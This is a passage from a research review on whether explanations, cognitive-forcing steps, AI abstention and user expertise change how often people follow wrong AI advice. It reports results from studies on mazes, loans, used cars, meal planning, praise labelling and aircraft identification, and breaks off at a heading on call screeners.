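Study 5 tested whether people value explanations as the model implies. Participants chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer and earning 50 for solving it with an explanation. The next offer for the explanation fell to 25 credits if they chose it and rose to 75 if they refused. After five choices, the credits they were willing to give up showed how much they valued the explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. A hundred credits were worth at most ten cents.

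### Why few explanations work like a maze path

When an AI explains its answer to a large maze by drawing a coloured line to the exit, following the line is much faster than searching the maze. The exit is right if the line reaches it without crossing a wall, but if the line crosses a wall, the AI has given no valid reason for its answer.

An explanation can reduce overreliance only if it makes checking the AI's answer faster than doing the task and lets people tell whether the answer is wrong. People have no reason to prefer checking if it takes as long as the task, and a quick check doesn't help if they can read the whole explanation and still not know whether the AI made a mistake.

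The explanations in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues were inconclusive, hard to check, or both. Highlighted words are quick to read, but they show what influenced the model, and a review with several words of praise may still be negative overall. An LSAT argument can be conclusive, but judging it means understanding the passage, which is most of the work of answering the question. Vasconcelos and colleagues account for the results similarly, suggesting that the reviews were too easy and the LSAT explanations too hard. But nobody measured how much effort the checking took, so researchers can make this account fit almost any result by supposing afterwards that the effort was high or low.

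Many tasks in this field could never have a conclusive explanation, because whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will repay depends on things that aren't on the screen. An explanation can show that the AI has misread a record, but not that a sensible prediction will turn out wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed their explanations to be perfect, with every error visible as a crossed wall. They note that real AI systems don't provide such explanations, and say they don't know whether their results apply when the stakes are high or the right answer is uncertain.

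Factual questions are more like the maze. Checking a claim through a link to its source can be faster than searching from scratch, which may be why links reduced agreement with wrong chatbot answers in the experiment described earlier, although most people never clicked one. In a control room, an AI adviser might recommend opening a valve because the pressure is too high. The operator can check the pressure on a gauge in seconds, but confirming that it is high doesn't show that opening the valve is the right response.

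*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites research in which people's ability to verify a claim themselves predicted reliance better than the presence of an explanation did. It also cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations brought no further improvement. We would expect this average result under the cost-benefit model if most explanations are hard to check or inconclusive.

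### Accepting more advice or judging it better

Two more experiments used explanations that participants couldn't easily verify. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues reported the first, a pilot study of lending, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022). They asked 121 lay participants whether to lend to 12 applicants, with recommendations from an AI that was wrong about four of them. One group saw only the AI's recommendation. Another also saw the profit or loss the AI predicted from lending and from not lending. A third saw how much weight the AI gave to each type of information, such as income or credit score. These weights were the same for every applicant, so they couldn't show which recommendations were wrong.

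People who saw the predicted profits overrode 29.1% of the wrong recommendations, while people who saw only the recommendation overrode 38.0%. The average across the three groups was 35.1%. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.14). A real difference would not be surprising, because the same model produced both the predicted profit and the recommendation. When the model misjudged a loan, both were wrong, and the profit figure made the mistake look more precise.

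In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which judged 75% of the cars correctly. Everyone saw the AI's overall advice. Some people also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and from the technical details, and some saw written explanations. When the advice was wrong, people who saw only the overall advice overrode it 43.8% of the time, compared with 35.4% for people who saw everything. Those who saw everything also followed correct advice more often, 77.4% of the time compared with 67.8%.

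The measures d′ and c, introduced earlier, can show what changed. A higher d′ means people are better at telling right advice from wrong, and a lower c means they are more willing to accept advice of either kind. The values below are approximate because they are calculated from each group's average rates.

| Task and display | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
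| Loans, recommendation only | 79.8% | 62.0% | 0.53 | −0.57 |
| Loans, weights | 81.6% | 62.5% | 0.58 | −0.61 |
| Loans, predicted profits | 83.8% | 70.9% | 0.44 | −0.77 |
| Cars, overall advice only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Cars, separate conclusions | 72.1% | 63.6% | 0.24 | −0.47 |
| Cars, explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| Cars, separate conclusions and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.38 | −0.56 |

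All the values of c are negative, unlike in the reanalysis of ten data sets, because these rates include cases where people would have agreed with the AI anyway.

In the car task, c (the threshold for accepting advice) was about 0.25 lower with the richest display than with the simplest, while d′ (the ability to tell right advice from wrong) was only 0.07 higher. People mostly became more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. In the loan task, the predicted profits lowered both c and d′, which suggests that people accepted more advice and were slightly worse at judging it.

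Showing the separate conclusions for cars had an especially clear effect. People followed correct advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). They seem to have been persuaded when the photographs and the technical details agreed, but seeing the two conflict didn't change their decisions.

The researchers in this experiment chose cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time, whether or not its conclusions from the photographs and the technical details agreed. In ordinary use, agreement may well be a sign that the AI is right, so the participants' habit of treating it as one could be more sensible than it looks here.

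The richest display still raised overall accuracy, from 61.8% to 66.9%. For every 100 cars, people followed about seven more pieces of correct advice and two more pieces of wrong advice. This is worse overall only if following wrong advice does more than about three and a half times as much harm as rejecting correct advice.

### Explanations that persuade

In several experiments, people who saw an argument followed more wrong advice than people who saw only the answer. The cost-benefit model doesn't explain this increase, although it does explain why some explanations lower overreliance and others make no difference. Under the model, people who don't bother to check an argument should do about as well as they would with only the answer.

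The news article *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) describes an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which lay participants diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw the diagnosis alone and by 21.1% if a language model also explained it. When the AI was right, explanations raised accuracy by 13.4%, more than the diagnosis alone did. Explanations also often made participants more confident, whether or not the AI was right.

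These participants may have read the explanations and found them convincing. A plausible argument is normally some evidence for a claim, because people usually find it easier to argue well for something true. But a language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. If its arguments for wrong answers sound as good as its arguments for right ones, reading them carefully doesn't help people spot the wrong answers.

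*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), tested the effect of an AI's written reasons on a real job. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 early-stage innovations should advance in a competition. Some worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some also saw its written reasons. People with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations than people without it. Compared with the recommendation alone, adding written reasons made people more likely to follow it but did not improve their decisions.

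A later version of the paper is less favourable to explanations. In that version, recommendations without reasons improved decisions, but recommendations with reasons did not (Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). In the 2025 version, both groups with AI did better than people without it. In both versions, written reasons led people to comply more without making better decisions.

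In the later version, people given written reasons were especially likely to follow the AI when it recommended rejection, and they rejected many more proposals that an expert panel thought should advance. These rejections were mistakes only in the panel's opinion, since nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded.

Jakubik and colleagues found a similar pattern with loans. When the AI predicted a loss, people who saw an explanation followed its advice 80.6% of the time, compared with 70.7% for people who saw only the recommendation. When it predicted a gain, the explanation made little difference. People may find it easier to accept reasons for turning something down, perhaps because a loss feels worse than a missed gain. The effect on loans could be chance (p = 0.08), but together the two studies suggest that an explanation's effect depends on what the AI recommends, so an average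 rate could hide a large increase in one kind of error.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a large experiment, varied how persuasive a language model's explanations were. None of the versions made a meaningful difference to people's accuracy compared with seeing the AI's prediction alone. The more persuasive versions may have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

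Explanations may also draw attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked participants' eyes while they considered AI advice on nurses' shifts. With an explanation on the screen, people spent more time looking at it and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. They didn't accept significantly more advice than people without explanations, so the change in attention did no clear harm here, but it suggests that people can read an explanation instead of checking the advice.

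*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the system presents evidence for and against each option without recommending one, and the person decides. This is meant to keep people from fixing on one answer, but it requires more effort from them. Cognitive forcing also requires more effort, but the system still recommends an answer.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested evaluative AI in an experiment on reporting illegal online content under European Union law. Evaluative AI improved people's accuracy and their handling of the AI's errors. When the AI made no error, a typical decision took 236 seconds with evaluative AI, compared with 204 seconds with conventional explanations. The reasons people wrote for their reports were no better. Bansal and colleagues tested a milder version of the same idea, two-answer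 explanations, which gave reasons for both options but still recommended one. These did not significantly improve accuracy.

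## Making people think before they accept advice

People who don't study an explanation can't use it to spot a mistake in the advice. Cognitive forcing tries to make people think about a case by changing when and how the advice appears. People may have to ask for the advice, wait for it, or give their own answer first. In the best-known experiment, these steps led people to follow fewer wrong suggestions but didn't make them more accurate overall. Later experiments have had mixed results.

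### An idea from medical diagnosis

The term "cognitive forcing" comes from medicine. Doctors who misdiagnose a patient often know enough to get it right, but they jump to a conclusion or put the evidence together badly. Courses can warn doctors about these habits, but doctors may not remember the warning when a patient arrives. Cognitive forcing is used while they are making the decision, and can be a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out", or an instruction to rule out an alternative before choosing a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which such steps improved diagnoses more than teaching did.

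Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice using the theory of fast and slow thinking. In their account, people rarely weigh each recommendation. They form a general rule, such as "this AI is usually right", and apply it until something interrupts them. An explanation may fail to do so, because its mere presence can make the AI look competent. Buçinca and colleagues see intuition as useful, since experts rely on it to recognise familiar patterns, but they note that it sometimes misleads experts too.

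The cost-benefit model from the maze experiments gives another reason to expect forcing to work. Once people have worked out their own answer, copying the AI no longer saves them that effort.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing in the meal experiment described earlier, with 199 participants. Participants chose an ingredient to remove and a replacement, each from a list of about ten. Someone guessing would pick the main source of carbohydrate about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1%.

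The simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and proposed four replacements. It explained each one by estimating how much carbohydrate the swap would cut and how similar the flavour would be. In the two comparison designs, all of this appeared at once. One also showed the AI's confidence when it was low.

The three forcing designs showed the same suggestion and explanation in other ways:

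- **On request:** The advice stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button. Earlier research had found that people may resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their own idea.
- **Answer first:** Participants made both choices alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The researchers expected people to wonder why the AI disagreed with them.
- **Wait:** A message said that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds. The researchers hoped that people would form a guess in the meantime and use the explanation to test it.

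Some participants also worked through a block with no AI. The table pools the two comparison designs and the three forcing designs, as the researchers did in their main analysis.

| Outcome | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong-advice trials, ingredient to remove** | | | |
| Correct | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same as the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |
| A different wrong answer | – | 27% | 26% |
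| **Wrong-advice trials, both choices** | | | |
| Correct | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Same as the AI's wrong answer | – | 30% | 26% |
| A different wrong answer | – | 68% | 65% |
| **All trials** | | | |
| Correct ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Both choices correct | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, forcing people to think before they accepted its advice lowered overreliance from 64% to 48% and raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 27%. People with no AI answered correctly 49% of the time. Compared with them, the error rate was 41 percentage points higher for people who saw the advice at once and 22 points higher for people who were forced to think first, so forcing prevented nearly half of the extra errors.

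For the full decision, overreliance was 26% with forcing and 30% without, which isn't a significant difference. People counted as following the AI only if they matched it on both choices. Someone who removed the ingredient the AI wrongly named but then chose the second replacement on its list counted as having made a different mistake. More than half of the people who removed the AI's wrong ingredient did this, so the 30% understates how many people the AI misled. The share of people who got both choices right did rise significantly with forcing, from 3% to 9%.

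### Why overall accuracy stayed the same

Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy across all the cases. Nine of the 12 scored cases in each block came with correct advice. We can calculate from the averages that, in those nine, people found the main source of carbohydrate about 72% of the time when the advice appeared at once and about 67% with forcing. The researchers didn't test this difference, and it could be due to chance, but it suggests that people with forcing also rejected more correct advice.

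The measures d′ and c can separate the two effects. On the choice of ingredient, d′ was about 0.22 without forcing and 0.49 with it, so people became better at telling right advice from wrong. They also became less willing to accept advice of any kind, as c rose from about −0.47 to −0.20. Most explanations in the experiments described earlier did worse, because they mainly made people more compliant.

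Forcing is more useful when the AI is wrong more often. In 100 cases like these, it would gain about five correct answers where the AI was wrong and lose about four where it was right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would gain about one correct answer per 100 cases and lose about five. It would then be worth using only if following wrong advice did at least five times as much harm as rejecting correct advice.

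Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only on the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. That would avoid much of the loss, but the software would have to predict which cases those are.

### What the experiment leaves open

Every design with AI included explanations, so the experiment compares forcing plus an explanation with an explanation alone. Forcing might work by getting people to read the explanation, as the researchers intended, or by getting them to think about the meal, in which case the explanation may be unnecessary.

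The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, but the experiment was too small to rank them. The researchers analysed 663 decisions with wrong advice, three from each block, or about 44 blocks per design. The designs may also work for different reasons. If the advice appears only on request, someone who never asks can match the AI's wrong answer only by coincidence. Overreliance could therefore fall with that design because people never saw the advice, rather than because they judged it better.

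The methods differ more clearly in how much time they take. Clicking a button takes a moment, while the 30-second wait adds six and a half minutes to a block of 13 questions. The whole study took an average of 15 minutes. The researchers didn't report time as an outcome, so we can't say how much longer people took when they had to answer first.

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between reducing overreliance and pleasing users, but their direct comparisons only partly support it. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than the comparison designs (2.95 against 2.64). Ratings for trust (3.72 against 3.91) and wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) were slightly but not significantly lower with forcing. Participants found the task about equally difficult with either kind of design, and harder with no AI.

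The evidence for a trade-off is mostly correlational. Participants who trusted or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, and those who found the task harder were better at identifying the main source of carbohydrate. These correlations could arise even if all the designs were equally popular, because people who trust an AI more tend to follow more of its mistakes.

A forcing step may also irritate people more after months of use than in a 15-minute study. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 paper on the roles of language models in decisions, cites work suggesting that forcing can even worsen automation bias. One of its examples is alert fatigue, in which physicians see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them.

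### Holding back part of the explanation

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) includes the comparison that the meal experiment lacked. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial one. The partial explanation is meant to force people to think, because they have to supply the missing reasoning themselves.

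People followed fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, but a full explanation reduced overreliance more. Full explanations tend to help when people can easily check the answer, as they can with the length of a path or the spelling of a word. These results therefore don't support hiding part of a good explanation.

### Answering first and then hearing why you are wrong

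*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested the answer-first step with a different kind of explanation. The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as a 62-year-old retiree who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. A simulated AI was right about ten of the 14 people.

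One group saw ordinary explanations, which gave reasons for the AI's choice. Others saw contrastive explanations of why the AI's choice was better than an alternative. One version appeared immediately and compared the AI's choice with the one many people would make. In the answer-first version, participants chose an exercise and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. The remaining groups either saw a comparison with a randomly chosen alternative or had no AI.

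Answering first made no difference to overreliance. The rate was 59% for people who answered first, 58% for people who saw a contrastive explanation at once, and 58% for people who saw an ordinary one. Overall accuracy was also similar (57%, 56% and 58%, in the same order), so there is no sign that people who answered first rejected more correct advice. The estimate is precise enough that an effect as large as the one on ingredient choices in the meal experiment is unlikely.

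In earlier studies with ordinary explanations, answering first had reduced overreliance. The researchers suggest that an explanation aimed at a person's own answer is more persuasive, and that this cancelled the benefit of answering first. The experiment can't confirm this, because no group answered first and then saw an ordinary explanation.

The errors chosen for the AI may also explain the result. When the AI was wrong, it suggested an exercise that lay people were likely to choose by mistake, and answering first can't protect people from wrong advice if their first answer is the same mistake. People with no AI were right only 29% of the time on these cases, compared with 49% for the choice of ingredient in the meal experiment.

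The answer-first group felt less competent than the other two groups and less connected to the AI, although they didn't find the task more demanding. On five later questions without AI, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 32% for people who had never had AI. People who had seen ordinary explanations scored 39%, which wasn't significantly lower. The experiment was too small to show whether forcing helps people learn.

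### Questioning an AI's plan

The meal experiment had no step in which people were asked to look for faults in the advice. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested steps that come closer to this. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. For each task, the AI produced a plan and then a draft based on it. Three of the plans each contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

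Participants first judged whether the work was ready to use. They then completed one of these steps before giving their final judgement and written feedback:

- **Assumptions:** They picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed when it chose that step.
- **What if:** They picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** They answered the question about assumptions and then the what-if question.
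- **No forcing:** They clicked "Proceed".

Overreliance here means accepting faulty work without noticing the error. The assumptions group did this least and the what-if group did it most, a significant difference. But neither group differed significantly from the people who only clicked "Proceed". The experiment therefore suggests that asking about assumptions is better than asking what-if questions, but it does not show that either is better than asking nothing.

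The paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that the assumptions step reduced overreliance most effectively. The assumptions group had the highest accuracy in the raw data, but a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, gives it lower odds of accurate feedback than the group with no forcing. In that analysis, faulty plans were also easier to judge than sound ones, again the reverse of the raw data. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Either way, we can't tell from this analysis whether the step helped.

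Forcing didn't lead people to reject more good work. The group with no forcing wrongly criticised sound plans most often and the assumptions group least often, though these differences weren't significant. The groups also reported similar mental effort. The session took about an hour, but the paper doesn't compare how long each step took. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, even though people who answered it missed the most errors, so users' opinions are a poor guide to which forcing step works.

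### An AI that sometimes declines to advise

AI abstention means the system gives no advice on some cases. People then have to decide those cases alone, as they would with a strict forcing step, so they can't follow wrong advice on them.

The benefit of withholding an AI's uncertain answers depends on how well its confidence predicts its errors. In the review experiment by Bansal and colleagues, withholding the AI's 25 least confident answers would have removed nearly all the wrong advice, but also 18 correct answers.

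Abstention could also change how people treat the advice they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. Participants always answered first. One group received advice every time. Those in the other group were told that the AI would advise only when it judged that its advice would help. They saw the message "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, but the researchers had picked those two at random.

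On the last two decisions, everyone received advice to change their answer. The researchers compared people who rated their own financial skills highly (the top 30%) with everyone else.

| Self-rated financial skill | Accepted advice, AI always advised | Accepted advice, AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| High | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between the two groups, although the fall among people with lower self-rated skill could be chance. Among people with high self-rated skill, abstention seems to have prevented a decline rather than made them more receptive to advice. When their initial decision was wrong, they accepted advice about equally often before the first abstention (61% with abstention and 57% without). Afterwards, the rate rose to 67% with abstention and fell to 41% without it.

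Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people get tired from constantly comparing advice with their own judgement, and that abstention gives them a rest. Confident people reported less mental burden with abstention (2.1 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale). But the researchers estimate that this relief accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

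This experiment has no overreliance rate because all of the AI's advice was correct. Each decision had two good options and the AI always recommended one of them, so rejecting the advice was not a mistake for participants who had already chosen the other. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with an AI that abstains when it is unsure and is sometimes wrong when it advises, to find out whether confident people also become more willing to accept wrong advice after the AI has abstained.

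### Who benefits from forcing

People who dislike effortful thinking may have the most to gain from a step that requires it, or they may do the minimum and move on. Buçinca and colleagues checked this in the meal experiment with four questions on need for cognition. They split the participants at the median score and analysed each half separately. These are the results for wrong-advice trials:

| Outcome | High need for cognition: advice at once | High: forcing | Low: advice at once | Low: forcing |
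|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ingredient to remove | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Same wrong ingredient as the AI | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Both choices correct | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude, on weak evidence, that making people think before they accept advice mainly benefited those with a high need for cognition, and warn that it could widen the gap between them and people with a low need. The fall in overreliance on the choice of ingredient was statistically significant only in the high group, but it was 20 percentage points there and 13 in the low group, and a difference of seven points could easily be chance in samples of this size. Both groups became significantly better at finding the correct ingredient.

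When the AI's advice was shown immediately, people who enjoy thinking followed its wrong answer much more often than the others did (77% against 50%). The two groups found the correct ingredient about equally often, so the others' lower rate doesn't mean they were better at spotting the AI's mistakes. They gave more wrong answers that the AI hadn't suggested, which don't count as overreliance.

People with a high need for cognition trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the comparison designs, while people with a low need for cognition rated both about the same. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that the second group might accept, and benefit from, stricter forcing designs.

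Later papers often treat the difference between the groups as established. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites it as a reason to consider need for cognition when adapting AI support to the user. In *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) cites it as evidence that prompts to reflect don't help everyone equally. In the experiments with partial explanations, people with a high need for cognition did benefit more from the AI's explanations. But in a study of loan approvals, Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people with high and low need for cognition. In the exercise experiment, need for cognition made no significant difference to how much people learned from contrastive explanations.

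## Trained people and lay participants compared

Most published rates come from lay participants, as in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. A few researchers have given trained people and lay participants the same task and advice. In the two experiments that counted how often each group followed an AI's wrong advice, the trained group did so less often, but it isn't clear that training was the reason.

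"Trained" can mean that people know the task well enough to recognise a wrong answer, that they have used a particular aid long enough to learn when it fails, or that they are accountable for what happens if they are wrong. A control-room operator normally meets all three conditions, but participants in an experiment seldom have more than the task knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that professionals overrely on AI less often than lay participants. Among the studies covered in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), all four that found no automation bias had tested experts on tasks like their own. Three other studies of such experts found only weak bias. But these studies also differ in many other ways, so comparing professionals and lay participants on the same task gives better evidence.

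### Tutors and lay participants judging praise

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific to judge how tutors had praised students for solving a maths problem. Effective praise names something specific the student did and credits effort rather than talent, so "good job" alone is not effective. All participants studied these guidelines, then judged five sets of 20 responses. One set had no AI help. The other four had labels from GPT-4, and three of those also had explanations. Four of the 20 labels in each AI set were wrong.

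| Outcome | Tutors | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers where the AI was wrong** | | |
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Label only | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Label and written reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Label and highlighted words | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Label, highlights and reasoning | 71.8% | 83.9% |
| **Wrong answers where the AI was right** | | |
| No AI | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Label only | 20.6% | 13.4% |

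With labels alone, the tutors' overreliance rate was 9.5 percentage points lower than the Prolific participants'. The excess error was about 14 points for tutors and 22 for Prolific participants. But the tutors also rejected more correct advice.

Without AI, the tutors were no better at the task than the lay participants, perhaps because everyone had just read the same guidelines. Greater skill at spotting errors is therefore unlikely to explain the tutors' lower overreliance rate. With labels alone, the two groups were equally good at telling right labels from wrong ones (d′ was about 0.41 for tutors and 0.42 for Prolific participants). But the tutors were less willing to accept any label, right or wrong (c was about −0.62 for tutors and −0.90 for Prolific participants), which may explain their lower rate. Both groups took six or seven seconds per response, so the tutors didn't spend more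 time checking.

The tutors' reluctance made them less accurate. Averaged over all five sets, they were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 74.7% for the Prolific participants. With labels alone, the tutors would do better than the Prolific participants only if the AI was wrong more than about 43% of the time, assuming both groups treated a less accurate AI as they treated this one.

When the AI gave written reasoning, the gap in overreliance shrank to 4.7 points and was no longer significant, mainly because the tutors followed more wrong labels. The gap widened again when the reasoning came with highlights, so the result doesn't establish that written reasoning cancels the effect of training.

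The groups also differed in age, with the tutors averaging 22 and the Prolific participants 39. Chen and colleagues used convenience sampling (recruiting whoever is easy to reach), so age or some other difference between the groups could explain the gap.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In the second comparison, the trained participants really were better at the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had ten seconds or less to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually saw advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time.

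The main analysis covers the easier aircraft, which participants could identify from what was on the screen. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The paper's raw figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because their denominator includes trials on which the AI was right.

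These figures don't count participants as following the AI if their first answer already matched its wrong one, so they aren't overreliance rates in the usual sense. The denominator also includes people whose first answer was wrong, so they aren't rates of harmful switches either. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is close to chance. If first answers in the main rounds were as accurate as in practice, the cadets changed about 11% of their correct answers to wrong ones, and the public about 35%.

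The cadets' skill may account for much of the gap, because people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their own answer. Practice scores didn't predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against this explanation, but the scores were based on only five aircraft and so are a rough measure of skill.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, on 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These are again percentages of all trials with AI advice, and the advice was correct on only about half of them, so both groups would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include everyone who didn't switch answers, even people who were right from the start and saw the AI agree. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the cadets' caution, like the tutors', led them to ignore good advice.

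The cadets paid more attention than the public to what they were told about the adviser. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when told the AI or analyst had been tested extensively and 4.6% when told testing was still under way. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. People working with an unfamiliar aid need to use this kind of information.

These results are hard to attribute to West Point's training. The academy selects its cadets, and 72% of those in the experiment were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, when far fewer people had used AI. Nobody in either group was accountable for mistakes, and the cadets earned a small amount of course credit for finishing, regardless of performance.

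### Professionals who discount good advice

Logg et al. (2019) found a similar reluctance among 70 US national security professionals, whom they compared with 301 Mechanical Turk workers. Both groups estimated a man's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. They then saw advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or a person and could revise their estimates.

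The professionals gave little weight to either kind of advice. The lay participants moved their forecasts further towards an algorithm's advice than towards a person's. They were more accurate than the professionals when the advice came from an algorithm, and about equally accurate when it came from a person.

Most of the advice was good, so ignoring it was usually a mistake. The exception was a forecast that gave a 12% chance of one country imposing sanctions on another over a cyberattack, but the sanctions came two days before the deadline. One badly wrong forecast isn't enough to show whether the professionals' reluctance to take advice would protect them from an unreliable adviser.

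Some of the estimates these professionals were asked to make fell outside their specialties. On a seven-point scale of how often they made forecasts at work, they averaged 3.7, compared with 2.3 for the lay participants. The professionals had no experience with the algorithm, and the reward for accuracy was extra entries in a raffle for an iPad.

Wolczynski and colleagues describe the same pattern in their summary of earlier research, with experts discounting good advice and novices following poor advice. A low overreliance rate among experts may therefore come with a high underreliance rate.

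### Experiments closer to an operator's job

Military researchers have tested people on decisions that resemble their future work. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report 2024 experiments with 81 Australian officer cadets. The cadets watched films as if through a remote-controlled gun's camera, with orders to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some films had labels naming what was on the screen, as object-recognition software would, and some of the labels were wrong.

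Whether the AI's labels were right, wrong or absent made no significant difference to how often the cadets decided correctly. By contrast, lay participants who imagined controlling an armed drone usually reversed their decision when a robot disagreed. The cadets had trained with shooting scenarios, but they also had other reasons to ignore the AI. They could see whether someone was holding a rifle or a camera, and the researchers had told them that labels could be wrong. A "rifle" label is also not a recommendation to shoot. The experiment had no lay group for comparison, and because each cadet saw only 12 films, it could have missed a moderate effect.

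*Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) tested serving personnel on a much larger scale. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 members of the Israeli military used a replica of an AI targeting system in two experiments. Shereshevsky (2026), a co-author, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

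This result doesn't measure how often military staff would accept a wrong target. They might trust the AI less than they trust an intelligence officer and still approve most of its mistakes.

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015) describes experiments in which an aid proposed an air traffic controller's own earlier solution to a conflict between aircraft. The controllers believed the solution came from automation and rejected it 25% of the time. They may have distrusted the machine, or they may not solve the same conflict in the same way twice.

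*Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* reports another experiment on aircraft conflicts, in which 24 people each made 2,400 decisions, either alone or with an aid that was right 90% of the time. They had far more practice than participants usually get, but the abstract doesn't describe them as air traffic controllers.

Evidence from pilots and clinicians is just as hard to compare with lay rates. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), one of eight pilots without AI chose an overcrowded airport without considering its traffic. With different versions of an AI that also overlooked the traffic, six, four and three of eight did so. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading AI advice lowered professionals' accuracy on a dermatology task from 51% to 44% and nonexperts' accuracy on an art task from 51%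 to 34%, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the professionals' smaller drop to training.

There is even less evidence for control rooms. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a test of a decision aid for nuclear power plants with 32 graduate students, whose backgrounds resembled those of new operators. They first completed training and qualification tests, but they weren't running a plant. A search of the research archive arXiv found no experiment that reports how often working control-room staff accept wrong AI advice. Such a figure may exist, since the search did not fully cover PubMed or the wider web.

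### Call screeners with faulty risk scores

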